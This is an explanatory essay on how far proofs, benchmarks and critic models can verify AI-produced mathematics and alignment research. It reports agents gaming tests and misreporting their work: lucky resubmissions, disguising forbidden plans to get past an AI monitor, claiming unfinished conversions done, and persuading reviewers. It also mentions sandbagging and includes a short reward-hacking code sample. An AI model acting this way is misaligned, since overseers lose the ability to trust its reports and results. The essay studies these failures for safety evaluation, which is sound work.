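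Even the 42% figure needs to be read with some care. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, initially classed five families as having Lean code only for a companion result or supporting lemmas, not for the headline claim. A reader who sees a Lean badge on one of these families could easily assume that the headline claim had been machine-checked.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports, citing Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Reports disagree about who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit, relying on the company's word, while Infobae credits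 outside experts. A kernel would reject a proof with a wrong sign, which a tired reader may miss.

Outside mathematicians have found the collection hard to assess. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He thought seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about those without Lean verification. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's review had missed, but the main conclusions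 survived.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. ChatGPT called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. Neither reaction settles whether the theorems are true. A machine check protects correct but badly written work from rejection and readers from eloquent mistakes. This is a good reason to follow the advice of the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend, who thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

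### The proof and the paper can differ

A Lean proof verifies a theorem but not the written argument that comes with it, as a dispute about an earlier OpenAI result showed. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and released a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match. At one step, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of the input, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves less. At another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

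They explain how this happens with a school-level example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that used the wrong factorisation, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. An AI doing such a translation revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing requires it to preserve the original reasoning, so it can replace a faulty step in the written argument with a valid one.

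Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who uses an intermediate step from the paper, believing that Lean has checked it. An alignment report could mislead in the same way by placing a verified theorem next to unverified claims about why it holds and what else follows from it.

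Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Their argument rules out a perfect translator for every text. It does not imply that translation usually fails on ordinary papers, and the results in *Paper2Lean* suggest that it doesn't.

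A machine-checked theorem can also be weaker than its announcement suggests. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which doesn't count under the official description of the prize problem unless further properties are proved. Woit is only one critic, and a hostile one, but running the kernel again couldn't settle the dispute because it is about what "existence" should mean.

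### Could anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Some researchers want to apply machine-checked proof to AI systems themselves. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people will be able to control powerful AI only if they build systems that provably meet requirements set by humans. They expect a powerful, untrusted AI, rather than people, to search for the proofs. This can work because checking a proof takes little computation and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it. Computers could then run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the requirements.

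Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

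The guarantee may be a probability, for example that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below one in a million.

Critics object that nobody can define "harmless" exactly or write down a complete model of the physical world. Andrew Dickson raises the second objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof is about symbols and that our descriptions of people, cells and societies only roughly match the real things. The monitor example shows why the first objection is serious too. If a laboratory replaced the empty definition of harm with a list of banned phrases, the theorem would have real content, but a model could still do harm without using any phrase on the list.

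How well a proof can rule out harm depends heavily on its world model. Let *ε* be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the model is adequate, and let *δ* be the probability that it isn't. In the worst case, an inadequate model always leads to harm, so the total probability of harm is at most *ε* + *δ*. If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is one in a hundred, the bound is about 1%. Making *ε* a thousand times smaller would still leave the bound at about 1%. People have to estimate *δ* by judging the world model, which an AI may have helped to write and may be very good at defending.

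Supporters reply that a specification doesn't have to capture all of human values. It can forbid particular outcomes, such as a power grid exceeding its safe load, and it can be stricter than necessary. A world model can include uncertainty, so that the proof has to hold across a range of possible worlds. Engineers can also watch for events the model didn't predict and respond by switching to a simpler, safer system. These replies are good for a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers already have models they trust, but much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because the ways it could cause harm depend on human beliefs and behaviour.

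Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took the narrower approach when it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme with Dalrymple as director. Under the original plan, AI systems would help experts write world models and specifications, and a "gatekeeper" would let an AI act only after checking a proof that its actions would stay within bounds. ARIA proposed to try this first in limited settings such as electricity networks.

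The claims about AI that researchers have proved are narrower still. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced a method for proving facts about small neural networks, and used it on 300-neuron networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. They could prove, for instance, that a network would give the right kind of advice for every position of the other aircraft within a given region. Here the specification was a set of ranges for distance, speed and angle, which an engineer can read and dispute.

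*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Running a network on every possible list gives its exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. Understanding how the network worked internally let the researchers write shorter proofs, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. This suggests testing an AI's explanation of another model by whether it yields a shorter proof or a better bound, without judging how persuasive it sounds. But small errors in the explanation added up and weakened the bounds, which is a serious obstacle for networks billions of times larger than these.

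Researchers have also checked a theorem about debate in Lean, though it concerns an idealised procedure rather than any real model. All of this work is nowhere near proving a claim such as "this language model does not deceive its users", which would need a definition of deception that fits every conversation. The conventional software around a model is a more promising target. A laboratory could state in a few lines that an agent's control program never opens a network connection without approval. An AI could then write both the program and the proof, and a person would read only those few lines and the definitions they use.

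## What do code, tests and benchmark scores settle?

Most alignment research produces programs and measurements, which a proof assistant cannot check. If an agent reports that its training method makes a model lie less often, people can only verify this by testing the model. They don't have to rely on the agent's account of the test, because a laboratory can require the agent to hand over runnable code, data and complete logs. Someone else can then run the code in a clean environment and score the result with a program that the agent cannot edit.

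A clean environment is a fresh computer, real or simulated, that holds only the files the agent submitted, so leftover files or unrecorded settings on the agent's own machine can't affect the result. Rerunning the code exposes invented numbers, and complete logs show any failed runs the agent left out of its report. The separate scorer stops the agent from raising its score by changing how the score is calculated.

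Rerunning an experiment also repeats its mistakes, because a bug in the code will be there the second time too. The code may also do exactly what the tests reward without doing what anyone wanted. Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and it knows that the tests will try every whole number from 1 to 16:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13}
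```

This function passes all 16 tests on any computer but gives the wrong answer for 17. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test in a way its designers did not intend. The usual defence is a held-out benchmark, a test that the researcher, human or AI, never sees while developing a method. Here, a few hidden questions about larger numbers would expose the error.

### The research loop

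Chen and colleagues built these precautions into their August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten faults out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They worked on one fault at a time, in a loop:

1. Four "librarian" agents survey the literature and write up each known method as a recipe.
2. Five research agents work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the scores so far, chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper. The system freezes this paper before the agent sees any results, so the agent can't rewrite its reasoning to fit them.
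3. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data, or training examples written by the agent itself or by a larger model. Another monitor rejects code that differs materially from the paper.
4. The approved code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used for AI training.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. It also tests general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualifies a method that clearly damages any of them.
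6. The agent posts its scores to a shared forum and starts again. The loop ends after 48 hours, or earlier if progress stalls.

The agents know which benchmarks count towards the score, but they never see the questions. The held-out data is stored under a separate user account, and the operating system lets only the evaluator read it. The evaluator receives a trained model and returns scores, so a well-written paper does not help the agent at that stage.

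Persuasion could still matter in two places. The monitors read the agent's code and paper before approving a method, and an agent might mislead them. Some benchmarks also use a language model to grade written answers, so an agent could train the target model to write answers that sway the grader. Chen and colleagues looked for this, among other forms of cheating.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

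share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model gave honest answers to 60% of the questions before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The evaluator combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, while an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall.

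### What the agents achieved

The best method for each fault closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The researchers later tried a leading method on a larger model, and the last column gives that model's size relative to the original.

| Fault | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
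| Deception | Stating under pressure something the model knows to be false | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
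| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth | 26% | 2× |

The agents were trying to raise these benchmark scores, so the held-out results are better evidence. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Optimising against several benchmarks seems to have been essential, since methods that the agents developed against only one did not generalise.

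The held-out test was more demanding for some faults than for others. The hallucination test used a different dataset and a different task, while the power-seeking test used unseen games from the same collection that the agents had been optimising against. The researchers also chose each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the other benchmarks for that fault. The deception benchmarks, for example, cover lying under pressure, and a model that no longer lies under pressure might still lie when instructed to.

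The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Selecting on those scores meant that the winners' results were partly luck, so the researchers needed another test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, talks to the target model and tries to provoke the fault. A judge model then grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length, and the gains carried over to the larger models. This is good evidence that the training changed behaviour beyond the benchmarks. It is weaker because the auditor and judge, like the agents, were versions of Claude, and related models may miss the same things.

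In a separate experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic describes the winning method as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, because it needed so few training examples. But this time the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The production procedure also has to address far more than these ten faults, and Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

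An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tried a similar approach on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The score is 1 if the strong model does as well as one trained on the correct answers. Anthropic reports that nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

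### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents' best method outscored the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The researchers acknowledge that the humans and agents did not compete under the same conditions. The humans submitted a written proposal and never saw a score, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per fault and learned from each result. This difference matters a great deal because the scoring used a geometric mean, under which a good idea with one weak spot scores zero. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability tests scored above zero. A person who had seen those results might have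 fixed the problem quickly.

Anthropic's headline figures for deception make the difference between agents and people look larger than it is. The agents are reported to have closed 85% of the gap, and people 20%. But the 85% is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. When Anthropic compares Claude's best method with the best human proposal, Claude's did only 20% better.

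Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems plausible for the search itself, but people had already decided which faults to study and which benchmarks to use. Running the agents' model cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers received.

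### When the agents cheated

Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting a test's answers from a remote service and by cherry-picking results, so Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the agents' whole record after each run, including their written reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), including those in which the cheating failed.

In 26 of the 39 flagged attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. One of these eight agents planned to copy a feature of a sycophancy test and "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Some attempts fall into more than one group.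 Only one flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. None became a reported result.

The eight attempts to fool the reviewer happened at the only stage where the agent's description of its work could affect the outcome. The resubmissions are easier to prevent, because an evaluator could average all of a model's scores so that it would gain nothing by trying again.

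There may have been more than 39 attempts, since nobody knows how many the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A scheming agent would try, so the low rate is weak evidence of how well the same precautions would work against one.

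### What a clean record proves

Even without cheating, test results support a weaker claim than many readers would expect. Suppose a model passes all 300 of its safety tests. If it fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all 300 is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after *n* passes and no failures is 3/*n*.

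A failure rate just below 1% would be excellent for a chatbot that recommends films. At that rate, a model that handles 10,000 requests a day could fail about 100 times a day. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million passes in a row.

The bound also applies only if the tests resemble the cases the model will meet later. Three hundred passes on questions in English show very little about how the model will handle questions in Thai, or an attacker who has spent a week looking for a weakness. A model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, the researchers sensibly rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. A benchmark of a few hundred questions is also nearly useless for detecting a fault that shows up once in a million conversations.

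### The best of 150 useless methods

Luck becomes a bigger problem when an agent can try many methods and report the best. Suppose that none of them does anything, and that random variation moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best will still seem to be an improvement:

| Useless methods tried | Average apparent gain of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
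| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 150 | 5.3 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

The agent doesn't have to lie about any of this. It can report the winning score accurately, and anyone who recalculates it from the same test results will get the same number.

A strict threshold for each method doesn't prevent false acceptances when many methods are tested. If the laboratory accepts any gain above 4 points, a useless method has a 2.3% chance of passing. With 150 useless methods, three or four will pass on average, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A second test on new questions, with the same threshold, cuts the chance that any useless method passes both tests to about 8%. The second test must not have been used in selecting methods, and the laboratory should use it sparingly, because an agent with repeated access could optimise its methods for that test too.

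Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best scores are biased upwards for this reason. The bias can't plausibly explain their main results, because the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, far more than luck of this size would, and also worked on other tests. The geometric mean also helps, because it gives a method zero unless the method appears to improve every benchmark. A useless method has roughly an even chance of appearing to improve any one benchmark, so with four benchmarks only about one in 16 useless methods would score above zero.

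Smaller differences deserve more suspicion. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so they rightly call the finding suggestive.

### A side effect that the tests let through

A test can be accurate and still give a misleading impression. The study's capability check disqualified a method only if the trained model scored clearly below the original, allowing for uncertainty in both measurements. With only 200 instruction-following questions, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass.

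In the appendix of a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to be chance, so each method passed, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for all ten drops together. If training had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the ten experiments used only five target models, and experiments on the same model share its original score. Even so, the training probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not establish that capability is unchanged.

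The revised version is also worded more modestly, though its main figures are unchanged. The August title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new one is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The conclusion now describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capabilities, whereas the earlier version had no such qualifier. The new title is more accurate because the agents need benchmarks to work against, and a poorly understood fault doesn't have any.

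### Faulty benchmarks

A benchmark can also be wrong. Its answer key may contain errors, or its tests may reject correct programs and accept broken ones. Before including a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand to check that the answers were right and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour.

That is more care than many users of public benchmarks take, but 25 is a small sample. Even if all 25 answers are right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 11%, by the same calculation as before. At that rate, a benchmark with 200 questions, about the average here, would have around 20 wrong answers.

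A few errors in a benchmark's answer key do little harm in a rough comparison of models, but they matter more when an agent spends days raising the score. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, and it can only score higher by reproducing some of the key's mistakes. An agent that raises the score to 100% has therefore made the model worse towards the end, and the score doesn't show when this began. A laboratory can guard against this by having people read a sample of the answers that changed from one method to the next, particularly once scores are high.

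### The case for more benchmarks

Despite these problems, some people want many more benchmarks for safety research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that AI companies speed up capabilities research by turning it into tasks with a measurable score, and that safety research will fall behind unless someone does the same for it. The November post calls for one large benchmark of how well AI models do safety research; existing ones cover only particular parts of the field. Researchers would learn from the new benchmark which tasks they can delegate to which model, and the leading companies might compete for the top score.

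It could also help to expose sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. frmsaul points to OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra had done this on safety research tasks. A low score alone wouldn't prove sandbagging, because the model might be bad at the work. It would be much more suspicious if a model did well on capabilities research and badly on safety tasks that need the same skills.

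The post describes what Carlsmith calls "number go up" tasks as suitable even for untrusted AIs. They are suitable only if the AI can't interfere with the scoring, which requires the kind of isolation that Chen and colleagues built. A popular public leaderboard would also give companies a reason to train on similar tasks. Scores might then rise faster than the models' ability to do useful safety research, so the organisers would have to keep part of the benchmark secret and replace it regularly.

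The main objection, which frmsaul also raises, is that people still have to decide which metrics are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to turn into a metric, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Some faults are also harder to score quickly than others. The agents could try so many methods because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that progress on such failures could lag behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

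### What people still have to read

One person would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to spend half an hour reading each of the 1,601 methods. Automatic scoring makes most of that reading unnecessary, because people can concentrate on the ten winners.

The winning methods may be hard to understand, however, because they became more complicated during the run for every fault. The best deception method, for example, combines six kinds of training example. In one pair, the model has to continue a passage containing a true or false statement, and it learns to correct only the false one. According to the agent's paper, this teaches the model to respond to whether a statement is true instead of contradicting everything it reads. The explanation is reasonable, but the score doesn't confirm it. The evaluator measured how often the trained model lied, and that rate could have fallen for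 some other reason. To test the explanation, someone would have to remove those examples, retrain the model and see whether it starts contradicting true statements.

Removing a method's parts one at a time would also show which ones it needs. An agent could do most of this work, and a laboratory could require it before a person reviews the result. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complicated ones did not reliably score higher, so simpler versions may often do just as well.

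People also have to check the benchmarks. With four to six benchmarks for each fault, including the held-out one, the inspection Chen and colleagues describe covers about 2,000 to 3,000 questions and responses. This is a lot of reading, but it stays the same whether the agents try 100 methods or 100,000. An hour spent checking a benchmark improves the judgement of every method the evaluator scores with it, so it is probably a better use of a reviewer's time than an hour spent reading one more paper.

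Having many results also makes them harder to combine. Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety assessments based on AI research may draw on much more evidence, with complex, hard-to-spot correlations between results. The agents in this study read the same survey and copied from one another's code. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, and on power seeking 95% did. If that technique has a weakness that the benchmarks miss, a hundred successful methods could all have it, and a reviewer who counted them as a hundred separate confirmations would be badly overconfident.

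## How much does a separate critic model add?

Someone still has to read the many parts of research that proofs and benchmark scores don't check, such as experimental design, code that no test covers, and the reasoning from results to conclusions. A laboratory can give some of this reading to a critic model, which receives the task and the finished work and returns a list of objections, usually tied to particular passages. A person then decides which objections are right.

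Checking an objection can be much easier than judging the whole work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes puzzles that show the difference. In one, a model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause of a long formula holds. A clause might be "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". A reader has to check every clause to be sure an answer is right, but a single failed clause proves it wrong, and a critic can point to that clause. Similarly, if a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, the critic only has to say that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4.

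A lack of objections from the critic is reassuring only if the reader knows how often the critic accepts flawed work. The critic can also raise false alarms, and a convincing false alarm may lead the reader to reject good work.

### From story summaries to CriticGPT

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, mainly tested critics on summaries of short texts. In one example, a model described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critic identified the setting as a video game. The story's last words were "Minecraft Steve", so a reader could confirm this in seconds. With a critic's suggestions, people found about 50% more flaws, and they found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

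The researchers also compared models' ability to tell whether an answer contained a flaw with their ability to state what the flaw was. They found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models grew, which suggests that a model's critique may leave out relevant knowledge the model has about a flaw.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. To know where the errors were, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each.

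CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time, but only 63% of the time for mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. McAleese and colleagues concede that some people could surely do better than the models. Their contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

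Critic models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also produced more false alarms, so a laboratory has to choose a balance between the two. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors working without it.

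The team also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it raised a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers who saw no critique. Part of this gap is due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to. The second reviewers who saw critiques had also just read an argument that the answer was faulty, and the comparison doesn't measure how many of those arguments were right.

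### Reviewing work that is hard to check

CriticGPT mostly reviewed short pieces of code. Ryan Greenblatt uses AI agents for long, loosely specified projects whose results are much harder to check. He described his experience in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

Greenblatt reports that agents often oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. He once asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The agent called this an "additive approach". He had to ask it directly before it conceded that it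 had not done the conversion.

He often has a separate copy of the model review the work, with instructions to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. This gives a reasonable picture in relatively straightforward cases. In harder ones, he found four recurring problems:

- When an agent commissions its own reviewer, it sometimes writes instructions that lead to a much less critical review.
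- An agent's write-up can convince the reviewer that the agent achieved something it didn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
- A reviewer's rating can be a surprisingly poor guide to actual progress, partly because runs that cheat achieve less but look better.
- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them to look for it and what kind to look for.

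The second problem is that agents can persuade AI reviewers. Agents said that they had left a missing part for "future work", or that they lacked time when there was no time limit, and these excuses often worked. The third problem gets worse if a laboratory runs several agents and keeps the project with the best review, because this tends to select agents that cheat.

Sometimes the reviewing model had detected the fault but didn't mention it. Greenblatt asked a model to merge several solutions to a task and describe how they differed. One solution blatantly cheated. The model didn't clearly point this out, but said so immediately when he asked. Saunders and colleagues had suspected a similar problem, that models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques.

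Greenblatt estimates that tailoring the instructions and reviews to specific problems resolved one problem by about 80% and a related one by about 50%, but he had to use his own judgement to design these measures. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if the agents had run their own periodic reviews while working on it. He suspects that the agents' work had in effect been optimised to pass reviews.

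All this is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although he also draws on what others have told him. Both models are older than the Opus 4.8 that Chen and colleagues used. He deliberately works near the limit of what agents can do, can't always tell dishonesty from incompetence, and doesn't count how often each reviewing problem occurred. His account is good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how common they are in ordinary use.

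Greenblatt also expects improvement. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AIs, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. These forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Many of the fuzzy tasks in alignment research are like this.

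### Papers with known faults

Controlled tests can measure some of these failures, because the experimenters know which work is faulty. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to introduce reasoning flaws into 133 papers accepted at AI and language-technology conferences. These flaws included turning a correlation into a causal claim, adding a conclusion that no experiment supported, and shrinking a result until it no longer justified the paper's claim about it. For comparison, they also made harmless changes, such as switching between British and American spelling.

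The researchers gave the original and altered papers to 12 automatic reviewers. If a reviewer noticed the faulty reasoning, its reviews should on average become more negative, give lower scores and comment more on the paper's reasoning. None of the 12 reacted significantly more to the faulty reasoning than to the harmless changes on any of these measures. As a control, the researchers simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered its score. Its reaction was significant on all three measures, so the test could detect a reviewer that noticed the faults.

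The test used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which stronger models have since replaced, so current critics may well do better. The faults were also brief, usually two or three edits in a whole paper, and a reviewer could reasonably care more about something else. People who checked a sample judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed about individual cases. But the reviewers had only general review instructions, and the result fits Greenblatt's observation that reviewers miss faults they have not been told to look for.

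*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept fabricated research. GPT-5 wrote papers about experiments that never took place, using tricks such as claiming extraordinary improvements or choosing only favourable comparisons. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored the papers. The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real submissions to a major AI conference. The stricter one roughly matched the conference's 32% acceptance rate.

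Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements did best. The AI reviewers accepted 67% of them at the stricter threshold and 82% at the looser one. Even the least successful trick got 32% of papers past the stricter threshold, about the same as the acceptance rate for real submissions.

Some reviewers noticed problems and recommended acceptance anyway. o3 flagged integrity concerns in 38% of the papers with extraordinary claims, but gave a third of those an acceptance-level score. When the researchers told reviewers to check for fabrication, the share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Half of the papers in this test were real, and the published rates don't separate them from the rest, so some of the extra acceptances may have been sound papers. Still, telling reviewers to check for fabrication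 didn't make their scores stricter.

Jiang and colleagues also tried asking only whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported material. o3 then flagged 98% of the fabricated papers, but also 84% of the real ones. Suppose a critic with these rates screened the 1,000 proposals from the earlier example, of which 200 are correct. It would pass only 16 of the 800 wrong proposals, but it would also reject 168 of the 200 correct ones. Two thirds of the 48 proposals it passed would be correct, compared with a fifth before screening.

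### What the critic can see

The reviewers in *BadScientist* saw only the text of each paper. If invented results are consistent with one another, a reviewer may be unable to tell from the text that the experiment never happened. A critic with the code and logs could check whether it was run.

A small test in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) shows how much the underlying documents can matter. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, invented a case in which a method for detecting sandbagging had given disappointing results at a larger scale, either because the method was flawed or because something had gone wrong in the experiment. They generated training logs, reports and research notes showing that the experiment was at fault, along with material that superficially suggested the method was flawed.

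One AI adviser argued for the correct explanation. Three others argued for the wrong one, with increasing aggressiveness. An AI judge that didn't know which adviser it was reading then rated how manipulative the advice was, from 0 for fair to 100 for totally misleading. These are the average ratings when the judge didn't know the correct answer:

| Adviser | Judge had the documents | Judge had only the advice |
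|---|---|---|
| Honest | 29 | 41 |
| Subtly misleading | 37 | 24 |
| Moderately misleading | 56 | 26 |
| Aggressively misleading | 63 | 31 |

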